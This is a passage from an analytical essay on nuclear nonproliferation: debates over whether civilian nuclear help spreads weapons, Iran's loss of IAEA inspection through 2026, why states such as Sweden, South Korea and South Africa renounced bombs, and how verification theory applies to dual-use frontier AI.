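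A submarine reactor of the American or British type can hold hundreds of kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. While the exclusion lasts, inspectors cannot apply their usual checks to this uranium. No state has yet used the exclusion, but Australia and Brazil have opened talks with the IAEA on how it would work. Australia is due to receive submarines with sealed reactors from the United States and Britain and has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. Brazil is building its own submarine reactor and enriches its own uranium, so its arrangements would set a precedent for other states with enrichment plants. Iran told the agency in 2018 that it intended to develop naval nuclear propulsion at some point.

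### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

The bargain was based on the assumption that giving countries help with reactors would make them more willing to forgo nuclear weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann, an American political scientist, argues in *Atomic Assistance* (2012) that civilian help has had the opposite effect. He collected more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation from the second half of the twentieth century and compared countries year by year, controlling for factors such as conflict with neighbours. Countries that received more assistance were on average more likely to start weapons programmes and to acquire bombs, especially if they faced an international crisis after receiving it. He supports the statistics with case studies, including American help to Iran before the 1979 revolution and Soviet help to Libya.

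According to Fuhrmann, civilian nuclear help trains scientists and provides equipment, which makes a weapons programme cheaper and more likely to succeed. A government may accept a research reactor with no thought of weapons, then consider building them ten years later, after a border war, when it already has people who know how to handle plutonium.

Nicholas Miller, also a political scientist, reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (*International Security*, 2017). He compared countries from 1954 to 2000, counting a country as having an energy programme if it had a power reactor operating or under construction. Countries with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons than other countries. Miller accepts that power programmes add technical capacity, but he thinks politics offsets this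 because a power programme attracts foreign attention, which makes a parallel weapons programme easier to detect, and gives a country more to lose from sanctions, since suppliers can cut off its fuel.

Fuhrmann and Miller can both draw on much the same history because they measure different things. Fuhrmann counts cooperation agreements, which include training and research reactors, while Miller looks for power stations. India's 1974 device used plutonium from a donated research reactor, so it is an obvious example for Fuhrmann but has little bearing on the effects of power stations. A country that received much training but never built a power station would count as heavily assisted in Fuhrmann's data and as having no energy programme in Miller's.

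Their headline claims are also arithmetically compatible. Suppose, for illustration, that a country without help has a 0.2% chance each year of starting a weapons programme, and that help triples this to 0.6%. Over 30 years, about 6% of unassisted countries and 16 or 17% of assisted ones would start a programme. Help would nearly triple the share of countries that start one, but about five in six assisted countries still would not.

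Neither result is very secure. Fewer than 20 countries have ever seriously pursued nuclear weapons, so reclassifying one or two of them can affect the results. It is also hard to separate the effects of assistance from the motives for seeking it. A government that already wanted a bomb had good reason to ask for a research reactor, so the reactor might wrongly appear to have caused the ambition. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, found that states receiving technical assistance from the IAEA related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to engage in weapons programmes. That fits Fuhrmann's argument but raises the same question about motives.

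The kind of help a country receives seems to matter more than whether it has nuclear power. Miller gives good grounds for thinking that a power station running on imported fuel is a poor start for a secret weapons programme. His findings are less reassuring about research reactors and fuel-cycle training, which can give a country skills useful for such a programme without making its electricity supply dependent on foreign suppliers.

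### Iran's enrichment and the loss of inspection

Iran joined the NPT at the start and has one working nuclear power station, at Bushehr, which Russia built and supplies with fuel. Iran began its enrichment plants in secret, using centrifuge designs from a Pakistani smuggling network, and did not need them to run Bushehr. It has said that it can't rely on foreign suppliers and wants its own fuel for future power stations and for a research reactor in Tehran that makes medical isotopes. It claims a right to enrich under Article IV.

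A 2015 agreement between Iran and six other powers limited Iran's uranium enrichment to 3.67%, enough for power-station fuel. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits the next year. In 2021 Iran began enriching to 60%, which broke the 2015 limit, but the NPT sets no limit on enrichment levels. Iran linked the 60% material to medical isotopes, but it had no evident civilian need for several hundred kilograms of it. By the IAEA's measure, the stock Iran held before the attacks of June 2025 would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

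On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards obligations because it had failed to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, which the agency had spent years investigating. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating.

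IAEA inspectors left Iran by the end of June, and in early July the country's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. That September in Cairo, Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures for resuming inspections. IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran* quotes Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, as welcoming renewed access to facilities the attacks had not affected. But on 20 November, Iran declared the Cairo agreement void, according to a Persian text of an IAEA report in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). A second war broke out on 28 February 2026, and attacks hit nuclear facilities again.

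By November 2026, inspectors could verify very little in Iran. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr. The agency believed that more than 200 kilograms of the 60% material remained at one site, but it couldn't confirm how much had survived or where it was. The agency aims to detect a diversion of fresh highly enriched uranium within a month, but it had been unable to check this stock for 17 months.

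Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to visit on the 13th, the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. In the same report, the IAEA wrote that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. This finding reflects missing evidence and does not establish that Iran is building a bomb.

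Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports the Iranian foreign ministry's position that the supposed non-compliance stems from the American and Israeli strikes. The strikes can't explain the non-compliance finding of 12 June 2025, which came before them. They better explain why inspectors lost access, at least at first, and the IAEA has acknowledged that the attacks created an unprecedented situation. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that, according to Grossi, no technical obstacle now keeps inspectors out.

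In September 2026, the IAEA's board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, the first time it had done so in 20 years. Russia and China voted against it and can veto any sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, called the move "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). The Statute's other penalties are hardly more promising, because Iran can make centrifuges without the agency's help.

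In Iran, safeguards did much of what their designers intended. Inspectors measured the declared stock of uranium enriched to 60% and pursued traces of material that Iran had not declared. Enforcement was the weak part. Other governments knew for four years that Iran was enriching uranium far beyond the needs of power stations, but they could not agree on a response that stopped it. When two of them used force, they damaged the plants and left inspectors unable to monitor the uranium.

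### The 2026 Review Conference

The NPT's members meet about every five years to review how the treaty is working. The 2026 review conference ended in New York on 22 May without an agreed final document, the third in a row to do so. Members last agreed on one in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026).

The immediate obstacle to consensus was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats quoted anonymously in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) said the United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its safeguarded facilities. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text to the meeting because he saw no consensus.

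Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, sees a pattern of conferences deadlocking over a single regional issue. The 2015 conference deadlocked over a proposed meeting on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and the 2022 conference over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station. On this reading, the failures reflect the need for unanimity among 191 parties more than any rejection of the treaty. Delegates in 2026 still expressed general support for it.

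The parties also disagree about whether the nuclear-weapon states have kept their side of the bargain. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. Before the conference failed, negotiators had removed from the draft a direct call for talks on a successor treaty, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The NPT remains in force, since its obligations do not depend on a final document. Article II therefore still binds the states that renounced nuclear weapons, but the disarmament talks promised in Article VI have no date.

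## Why did many states give up the option of nuclear weapons?

Most of the states bound by Article II never came close to building a bomb, but about 20 considered or attempted it and then stopped. In the 1960s, analysts predicted that 20 to 25 states could soon have nuclear weapons (Scheinman, 2021), but today nine have them.

### How many states tried

*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) counts 31 states that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 that launched one and ten that acquired weapons they could deliver. On these figures, 14 states explored a programme without launching one, and seven launched one without acquiring deliverable weapons. The count of 17 is slightly uncertain, since another summary of Bleek's paper gives it as 16.

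Other scholars get different totals. Miller's study of power programmes uses a dataset by the political scientist Christopher Way, which lists 17 weapons programmes from 1954 onwards, seven of them successful. Adding the American, Soviet and British programmes, which began before 1954, brings the total to 20.

The counts differ mainly because researchers disagree about when talk becomes a programme. Way counts a state as pursuing weapons once it takes an important step, such as a cabinet-level decision or work on technology with no other use. He includes Australia and Egypt, but the political scientists Jo and Gartzke leave both out. They treat Australia's role in weapons work in the 1950s as part of a British-led project, and they think Egypt's ambitions never became a programme.

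Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024), which builds on Bleek's work, counts a country as having acquired nuclear weapons only if it has an explosive device it can deliver. A test is neither necessary nor sufficient, so India's 1974 explosion would not have been enough by itself.

Ten of the 17 programmes on Way's list did not produce a bomb, but not all ten states renounced nuclear weapons. Iraq lost its programme after the Gulf War, Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Iran's intentions are still in dispute. The other seven countries (Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Egypt, Libya, South Korea and Taiwan) stopped without a foreign attack on their nuclear plants, though several were under heavy pressure.

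### Four cases

| Country | Gave up | Kept | Received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Plans for a plutonium bomb | Nuclear power and research | American reactor technology and cheap enriched fuel |
| South Korea | A weapons programme and a French reprocessing plant | Its power programme | Foreign reactors and fuel, and continued American protection |
| South Africa | Six finished bombs | A power station, a research reactor and its highly enriched uranium, under inspection | Better standing abroad, but no agreed payment |
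| Argentina and Brazil | Uninspected plants and any right to nuclear explosions | Power reactors and uranium enrichment | Inspection of each other's plants and easier access to foreign technology |

Sweden set up its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a bomb. Planners wanted the reactors to generate electricity and produce plutonium as a side effect. According to Miller, combining the two aims ended up making it harder to build a bomb. The reactors used American heavy water, and making weapons with them would have violated the spirit of Sweden's agreement with the United States. Sweden also needed a reprocessing plant, which would not have been economical for such a small power programme before 1975.

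By 1963, Swedish officials had concluded that reactors using ordinary water and enriched uranium would be cheaper. Those reactors produce plutonium less suited to bombs, and the United States would supply their fuel, at a deliberately low price, on condition of inspections. Many members of the governing Social Democratic party also opposed the bomb, and military officers worried that it would take money from aircraft and other conventional weapons. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968.

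South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, started a weapons programme in the early 1970s, around the time the United States withdrew about 20,000 of its troops. He arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States threatened to cut off nuclear supplies, and Canada threatened to withhold power reactors unless he gave up the plant. South Korea imported most of its energy, and the 1973 oil crisis had made it keener on nuclear power. It joined the NPT in 1975, cancelled the purchase in 1976 and ended the weapons programme in the late 1970s.

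Protection was part of the discussion too. *Atomic Assurance*, a book on alliances and proliferation, opens with a 1977 meeting in Seoul between the American ambassador and South Korean officials and scientists. One of the scientists suggested that American nuclear protection could solve the problem.

South Africa is the only state to have built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. It used its power programme to justify an enrichment plant, which then produced uranium for bombs. *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb* (Liberman, 2001) reports that the country had built six by the time it began scrapping them in 1990. It joined the NPT in 1991, but President F. W. de Klerk did not tell the public about the bombs until 1993.

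By then the Cold War was over, Cuban troops had left Angola and apartheid was ending. *A theory of nuclear disarmament* cites the foreign ministry's hope that disarming would help make South Africa a respected member of the international community. Some critics suspect that the white government did not want to leave bombs to its successor. The military and the arms industry resisted disarmament privately, but because the arsenal was secret, the government had no public doctrine of nuclear deterrence to renounce.

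Argentina and Brazil both built enrichment plants without international inspection while military governments were in power. Outsiders still disagree about how close to a weapon either meant to get, and Miller notes a debate over whether Argentina ever wanted a bomb. After both countries returned to civilian rule in the 1980s, their presidents visited each other's nuclear sites. In 1991 they created a joint agency, ABACC, under which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

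### Ukraine's inherited warheads

Ukraine became independent in 1991 with the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile on its territory, all of it Soviet-made. According to Hogklint (2025), it could have developed the weapons into its own programme, but it did not have operational control of them. Our World in Data therefore does not count Ukraine, Belarus or Kazakhstan as having possessed nuclear weapons.

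That classification is open to argument. *A theory of nuclear disarmament* points out that Ukraine could probably have broken the launch codes in time, and that its smaller tactical weapons did not need codes. However, the tactical weapons had all gone to Russia by mid-1992, well before Ukraine decided what to do with the larger ones. Keeping the larger weapons would have meant paying for maintenance and Russian-made replacement parts while defying both Russia and the United States.

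Ukraine joined the NPT in 1994 and sent its last warheads to Russia in 1996. In return, it got fuel for its power stations, American money for dismantling missiles, and the Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. The memorandum uses the word "assurances" for these promises, and none of the three countries committed to defending Ukraine if another broke them.

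### Testing the explanations

In 1996 the political scientist Scott Sagan set out three models of why states build or forgo nuclear weapons. In the security model, governments respond to foreign threats. In the domestic politics model, the decision depends on which politicians, officials and institutions would gain from it. In the norms model, it depends on whether governments expect the weapons to bring prestige or disgrace.

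Security helps to explain why South Korea started a nuclear weapons programme, since it faced a hostile neighbour and its protector, the United States, was withdrawing troops. It explains less about Ukraine, which gave its warheads to Russia despite having reason to fear it. Long and Grillot (2000) argue that neorealism, a theory that explains state behaviour mainly by power and threats, explains little about the South African and Ukrainian decisions. Farago replies that domestic politics and norms mattered in both countries but cannot replace security as an explanation.

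Security reasoning can fit almost any outcome. A Ukrainian government that thought only about security might have kept the warheads to deter Russia, or surrendered them because trying to take control of them could have provoked an attack. The government was clearly concerned about security, but we could not have predicted its choice from that alone.

Some direct evidence supports the norms model. A senior Ukrainian official described giving up the weapons and joining the NPT as "a kind of passport to the international community of civilized nations". But governments have good reason to describe concessions in flattering terms, and membership also brought practical benefits, so it is hard to know how much the norm itself mattered.

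Etel Solingen, another political scientist, argues in *Author's Response* that leaders who stay in power by expanding trade and investment have more to lose from acquiring nuclear weapons than leaders who rely on self-sufficiency and nationalism. In *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint* (1994), she proposed that coalitions pursuing economic liberalisation were more likely to accept regional nuclear agreements.

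Argentina and Brazil partly fit Solingen's argument. Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, the presidents who signed the 1991 agreement, were both opening up their economies, but the nuclear rapprochement had begun under their predecessors, who were less committed to free markets. South Korea is a harder case because Park built an export economy and also started a weapons programme. Solingen's argument explains why he could be pressed to stop better than it explains why he began.

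Gartzke and Kroenig, introducing a collection of quantitative studies, report that security guarantees reduce states' incentive to develop nuclear weapons. But Sweden gave up the option without belonging to a military alliance, and South Africa gave up its weapons without a nuclear-armed protector. France built a bomb even though it was in NATO.

Miller puts more weight on the threat of sanctions. He argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that sanctions since the late 1970s have deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes but have failed to halt those already under way. The deterrent effect is hard to see because governments that would suffer most from sanctions avoid triggering them, so sanctions mostly fall on governments that had already decided they could withstand them.

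The timing fits Nicholas Miller's argument about sanctions. Nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since, according to a Brown University profile of his research. In 1976, the United States made its economic and military support conditional on forgoing nuclear weapons. But the NPT was also gaining members over those decades, so sanctions can't explain the whole decline.

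The most direct evidence comes from a 1977 meeting where Taiwanese officials discussed how to respond to American demands over their nuclear programme. Most of them said that Taiwan had to accept the demands, because reactors would soon supply half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Miller concedes that Taiwan, South Korea, Sweden and Japan are easy cases for his argument, since all four were friendly with the United States and so more likely to give in.

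Sanctions may give a government little reason to disarm if it sees no way of getting them lifted. South Africa faced sanctions over both apartheid and its nuclear programme, and its leaders believed that stopping the programme alone would not end them. They dismantled the bombs only when they were also preparing to end apartheid.

There is therefore strong evidence that the threat of losing fuel and trade helped persuade South Korea and Taiwan, where the United States could carry it out. In South Africa, Argentina and Brazil, changes of government or political system seem to have mattered more. These are few cases, and most of the governments had several reasons to stop.

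### What renunciation left in place

States that gave up the option of nuclear weapons kept most of what they wanted from nuclear technology. Miller lists 28 countries that had power programmes between 1945 and 2009 and did not pursue weapons, though seven of them only inherited their reactors and four never finished building theirs. Members of the NPT can also run research reactors and make isotopes for cancer treatment.

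Many of these states also kept some latency, meaning that their civilian programmes left them able to build a weapon. Japan is the clearest example. It has an enrichment plant, experience of reprocessing and about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. A little under nine tonnes is held in Japan itself, enough for more than 1,000 bombs by the IAEA's planning figure. Japan intends to use the plutonium as reactor fuel, and inspectors monitor it.

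Japan has several reasons not to build nuclear weapons, including American protection, the NPT and public opposition, and Miller admits that their effects are hard to separate. He adds another reason, the commercial interests of the nuclear industry that gives Japan the means to build a bomb. After North Korea's 2006 test, industry officials opposed even considering a Japanese bomb because it might disrupt their plans for reprocessing. Japan could also have lost its imported uranium if it had started a weapons programme.

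Renouncing nuclear weapons did have drawbacks. South Korea's agreement with the United States has long restricted enrichment and reprocessing, which has frustrated its nuclear industry. More generally, Herzog (2025), in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, points out that any state that renounces nuclear weapons takes a risk, because it can't predict its security far ahead, but that states have still renounced them far more often than not.

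### After Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Russia broke its Budapest promises when it seized Crimea in 2014 and again when it invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Russia might not have dared to attack a nuclear-armed Ukraine, which is an obvious objection to renunciation. Nobody can know, and Ukraine would have needed years of work and money to turn the weapons it inherited into a reliable deterrent. But the objection doesn't depend on Ukraine having had a usable arsenal, because Ukraine still gave up a nuclear option in return for written promises, and one of the countries that made them then invaded.

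Polls in South Korea regularly find that around 70% or more of the public favour a national bomb. President Yoon Suk Yeol raised the possibility in January 2023. That April, the United States agreed to consult South Korea more closely on nuclear planning, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT. In November 2025, the two governments announced American support for South Korean nuclear-powered submarines and for a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing. Enrichment and reprocessing plants would shorten the time South Korea needed to build a bomb.

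The Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament in March 2025 that Poland should look at nuclear weapons options. The Polish debate has mostly been about protection by French or American weapons, rather than building a Polish bomb. Poland has chosen an American company, Westinghouse, to supply its first nuclear power station, and a weapons programme would put that project at risk.

Many states have gone beyond the NPT. By the end of 2025, 99 had signed or joined the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). South Africa and Kazakhstan are among its members. No nuclear-armed state has joined, and neither have South Korea, Poland or Ukraine.

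## At which levels do civilian and military uses overlap?

Sweden and South Korea could give up pursuing nuclear weapons and keep their reactors because a warhead is a separate object that a country can choose not to build. Most of what comes before the warhead has both civilian and military uses. In AI, the overlap extends to the finished model.

### Knowledge, materials, facilities and end products

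| Level | Nuclear technology | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Large overlap in physics, chemistry and engineering, but weapon design is separate | Almost complete overlap in research on how to train and run models |
| Materials | Large overlap in uranium and plutonium | Large overlap in chips and general training data, less in specialised data |
| Facilities | Large overlap in reactors, enrichment plants and reprocessing plants | Large overlap in data centres |
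| End products | No overlap between electricity and a warhead | Almost complete overlap in trained weights, partial overlap in the systems built on them |

Engineers in a civilian nuclear programme learn how chain reactions behave and how to handle plutonium, which weapons engineers also need to know. They don't learn how to make the material explode, but the CIA estimated in 1957 that a country with large reactors and processing plants could start a weapons programme with a small further investment in an ordnance laboratory and weapon design.

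Civilian and military nuclear programs also use much the same materials. In 1955 Gerard Smith, who advised the US Secretary of State on atomic energy, expected many countries to produce large amounts of fissionable material "equally useful for peaceful or military purposes". The overlap is greatest for separated plutonium, which can be used in certain reactors or in a bomb. Civilian and military uranium are easier to tell apart because inspectors can measure the enrichment level.

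Enrichment and reprocessing plants can serve civilian or military purposes. A 1963 US intelligence estimate described the early stages of the plutonium route as "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". Only the workshops that shape the metal and assemble the weapon are purely military.

The overlap between civilian and military nuclear technology ends at the warhead, which isn't used to generate electricity. India's "peaceful nuclear explosion" of 1974 is the closest to an exception, but the NPT's ban covers all nuclear explosives, so inspectors don't have to decide what an explosion was for.

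In AI, a better training method produces a better model, whatever the model is used for. In *The GPT Dilemma* (2024), Alan Hickey of OpenAI examines how well outsiders can tell civilian from military AI, and rates algorithms as the component for which this is hardest. The algorithms' broad principles are widely known, but companies keep the details secret.

The nearest equivalents of nuclear materials in AI are chips and data. A computer that models the climate could also run military simulations, and phones, games and finance all use advanced chips, so a buyer can give many civilian reasons for wanting them. Hickey expects battlefield chips to differ, because durability and security matter more than speed on the battlefield. But a defence ministry that analyses satellite images at headquarters could use ordinary chips. Pre-training data is too general to reveal much about its owner's plans.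 The smaller datasets used for fine-tuning can reveal more. For example, a company would struggle to explain why it needed thousands of labelled pictures of missile launchers to train a customer-service assistant.

Large data centres use a lot of electricity and give off heat, so satellites may be able to show where someone is training a big model. Satellites can't show whether a bank or an army will use the model, and the same data centre may serve both.

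The trained weights are a finished product, but they are still as general as the chips. Civilian and military uses diverge in the systems that developers build on the weights. A weapon's guidance system has to run on a small computer in a moving vehicle and can't wait for an answer from a distant data centre. A hospital's records tool has to connect to patient files and control who reads them. Inspectors could tell these two systems apart even if both were built on the same weights. They would have more trouble distinguishing an intelligence analyst's search tool from a market researcher's, because the two might differ only in the documents they search.

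### Detection and disclosure

Overlap doesn't by itself prevent agreements. Governments have negotiated limits on battleships, tanks and long-range missiles, all of which have civilian counterparts. Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that the difficulty of designing an agreement depends on two more specific problems. Each side has to be able to detect cheating by the other, without either having to disclose too many secrets.

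How difficult detection is depends on distinguishability, which Vaynman and Volpe judge by four attributes:

- Physical characteristics. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a merchant ship lacks, whereas the same microbe can be useful in medicine and in a weapon.
- Development pathways. Shipyards often built warships to individual designs and mass-produced merchant ships with simpler methods. Where both versions come off the same production line, an outsider learns little from watching the factory.
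- Deployment patterns. By the 1970s, Soviet and American space rockets stood on open launch pads, while many long-range missiles were in underground silos.
- Conversion speed. If turning the civilian version into a weapon takes a long time, other governments have a better chance of noticing.

The danger of disclosure depends on how integrated a technology is into the armed forces and the civilian economy. Integration has two attributes. One is the range of the technology's uses in each, and the other is its marginal cost (the cost of each additional unit), which matters because cheap technologies spread more easily. Vaynman and Volpe score military and civilian integration separately. Artillery, for instance, is used throughout armies but has few civilian uses beyond setting off avalanches safely.

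Suppose two countries agreed to ban armed drones. Inspectors would have to visit civilian drone factories to check that none was making armed ones. They could also estimate how many military drones the country could build in a war and identify which factories to bomb. They might even learn enough about the power systems to help a competitor in their own country. A country that was complying with the ban could therefore still have good reason to refuse inspections.

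Combining the two dimensions gives four predictions:

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Little integrated | Best prospects: few problems with detection or disclosure | Modest prospects: intrusive inspections of a narrow range of activities |
| Widely integrated | Modest prospects: monitoring from outside, or restricted inspections | "Dead zone": inspections are necessary but reveal too much |

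Volpe had developed the idea of distinguishability earlier, in work on 3D printing in nuclear programmes. He started from the security dilemma, in which a state that arms for its own protection frightens its neighbours into arming too. The neighbours have less to fear if they can see that a new plant is for electricity. 3D printing could make a plant's purpose harder to see, because a printer gives fewer clues to what it makes than a factory full of special moulds. It could also make the purpose easier to see, if inspectors could use the printers' digital records to trace each part. Distinguishability can therefore change as manufacturing methods change.

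### The test on 24 technologies

Vaynman and Volpe tested their predictions on 24 technologies, from machine guns to satellites, that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Five of these changed category over time, which gives 29 cases. They judged that 23 cases strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral.

The most persuasive cases are those where the negotiations changed when the technology did. In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. American intelligence had found that the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. The Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, missiles were going into silos, and space rockets had grown larger. Intelligence analysts could tell them apart in a 1971 estimate, the Americans stopped demanding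 inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

Other scholars credit better spy satellites for the change. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the 1971 estimate attributed it to differences between the rockets themselves. Better satellites surely helped, but they would have been less useful if the two kinds of rocket had still looked alike.

Space technology changed in the opposite direction. American officials in the 1960s were confident they could spot a nuclear weapon in orbit, so the 1967 treaty banning such weapons did not provide for inspections of spacecraft in orbit. During the 1970s, spacecraft became able to manoeuvre and dock, and a craft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned anti-satellite weapons. Three rounds of talks on these weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In 1984, the Reagan administration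 told Congress that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify and that inspections could reveal too much about American spacecraft.

Bad relations between the superpowers can't fully explain the failure. In June 1979 they signed SALT II, an agreement limiting long-range missiles, while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were making little progress.

The dead zone contains five cases: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. Only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. It bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no system for checking compliance. The Soviet Union would not have accepted inspections. The United States had already decided to end its biological weapons programme and assumed that the Soviets would gain little by cheating. The Soviets signed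 but still invested heavily in biological weapons. Negotiators later tried to add verification but failed, partly because biotechnology companies did not want inspectors near their research.

Vaynman and Volpe reasonably call this moderate support, since the treaty exists but nobody could verify it. Chemical weapons are harder for them to explain. Chemical technology has the same scores as modern biotechnology: hard to distinguish, little integrated in the armed forces and widely integrated in the economy. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 provides for intrusive inspections. In their online appendix, Vaynman and Volpe explain that the chemical industry was already heavily regulated and had fewer valuable secrets left, so governments could persuade it to accept inspectors. This is plausible, but it relies on facts about the two industries that a score of "high" or "low" leaves out.

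The count of 23 strong cases also somewhat overstates the evidence. Vaynman and Volpe predict only modest prospects for arms control when technology is hard to distinguish but little integrated. They count both the failed missile freeze and the successful NPT as strong support for this prediction, but a prediction that fits both outcomes is hard to disprove. They also count motor vehicles as strong support, although their summary of the results lists no attempt to limit them, perhaps because no state wanted to. More than half of the strong cases are conventional weapons that are easy to distinguish and widely integrated, which leaves few cases in the categories that matter most for nuclear technology and AI.

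The theory is most useful for explaining which obstacle negotiators will meet. It is less reliable for predicting whether they will overcome it. Vaynman and Volpe accept that power and domestic politics also affect the outcome.

### Why states let nuclear inspectors in

People who contrast AI with nuclear technology, including Klyman and Piliero, often start from the idea that civilian and military nuclear technology are easy to tell apart. Hickey also describes the division between nuclear weapons and nuclear power as clear. Vaynman and Volpe, however, score civilian and military nuclear technology as hard to distinguish on all four of their attributes.

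Vaynman and Volpe reach a different answer because they look at a different level. A warhead is easy to tell from a power station, but they scored the plants that produce fissile material, where safeguards inspectors do most of their work. The declassified American estimates are good evidence for their view. Besides the warnings of 1955, 1957 and 1963, the State Department concluded in 1968 that countries with the most advanced peaceful programmes would be nearest to a bomb. In 1975 a CIA study found that the distinction between civilian and military nuclear resources was fading. These officials were writing for colleagues who made policy, and had no obvious reason to exaggerate how hard it was to tell the two apart.

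One of them explained in 1967, during the NPT negotiations, that the treaty needed inspectors because American intelligence could often locate a nuclear plant without anyone's permission but usually couldn't tell what was going on inside.

Vaynman and Volpe argue that states could accept inspectors because nuclear technology is not widely integrated into the military or the civilian economy. It has three main uses (electricity, explosives and radioisotopes), is expensive, and is usually kept at separate, guarded sites. Inspectors can study an enrichment plant in detail and learn almost nothing about the country's tanks or aircraft.

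West Germany was a hard test of this argument, since it faced Soviet forces across its border. In 1967, its officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to spy on the West's nuclear industry, according to a State Department memorandum on their objections to the NPT. Vaynman and Volpe point out that the officials mentioned no risk to the rest of West Germany's defences. The officials also saw an advantage in inspections, which would show Moscow that West Germany had no secret bomb programme and so reduce its incentive to attack.

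An omission from one American memorandum is weak evidence of what West German officials feared, but the American response also suggests that the dispute was mainly commercial. According to Vaynman and Volpe, President Johnson offered to put the United States' own peaceful nuclear plants under IAEA inspection to calm suspicions of industrial espionage. That offer would have done little to reassure a government worried about its army.

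Inspections carry a military risk, because information about a nuclear plant can help an enemy attack it. Vaynman and Volpe considered this risk modest. It has looked greater since the bombing of Iran's enrichment plants in 2025, whether or not inspection data helped the attackers. But the information would be much less useful for attacking anything else.

### Where AI fits

Military and civilian uses of AI are also hard to tell apart, so on this theory the main difference from nuclear technology is that AI is more widely used. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI systems to look like peaceful ones from outside, so inspectors would need access to the systems' inner workings. Governments would refuse because the same technology supports so many other weapons and products. For example, an inspector who read a defence ministry's requests to its AI model could learn about the ministry's intelligence,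 supply problems and next aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe therefore put AI in the dead zone.

Vaynman and Volpe did not test this forecast. Their 24 technologies exclude components and technologies that merely improve other weapons, such as electricity and semiconductors. In the online appendix, they quickly score some of the excluded technologies, and rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and widely integrated. They left these technologies out mainly because arms control is about managing weapons. Including them would also have made the theory look better than it was. No treaties limit them, as the theory predicts, but governments had little to gain from such treaties anyway. Similarly, if governments never agree to limit AI, it may be because they don't want to rather than because they can't inspect it.

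"AI" is also a very large thing to put in one box. Hickey accepts that foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt for many tasks, are highly integrated and usually hard to distinguish. But he looks separately at four parts of their development and use:

| Part | How easily outsiders can tell civilian from military |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Algorithms very low, data low, computing power low to medium |
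| Capabilities | Lower as models become more general, improve in sensitive fields or have abilities that outsiders can't predict |
| Uses | Software medium, hardware high |
| Deployment | Higher if civilian and military versions specialise, lower if civilian progress carries over to the military |

Hardware gets the highest rating because it restricts what a model can do. A general model might predict the path of a long-range missile, but an interceptor built for shorter ranges still can't stop the missile. Hickey therefore considers limits on weapons more workable than limits on models.

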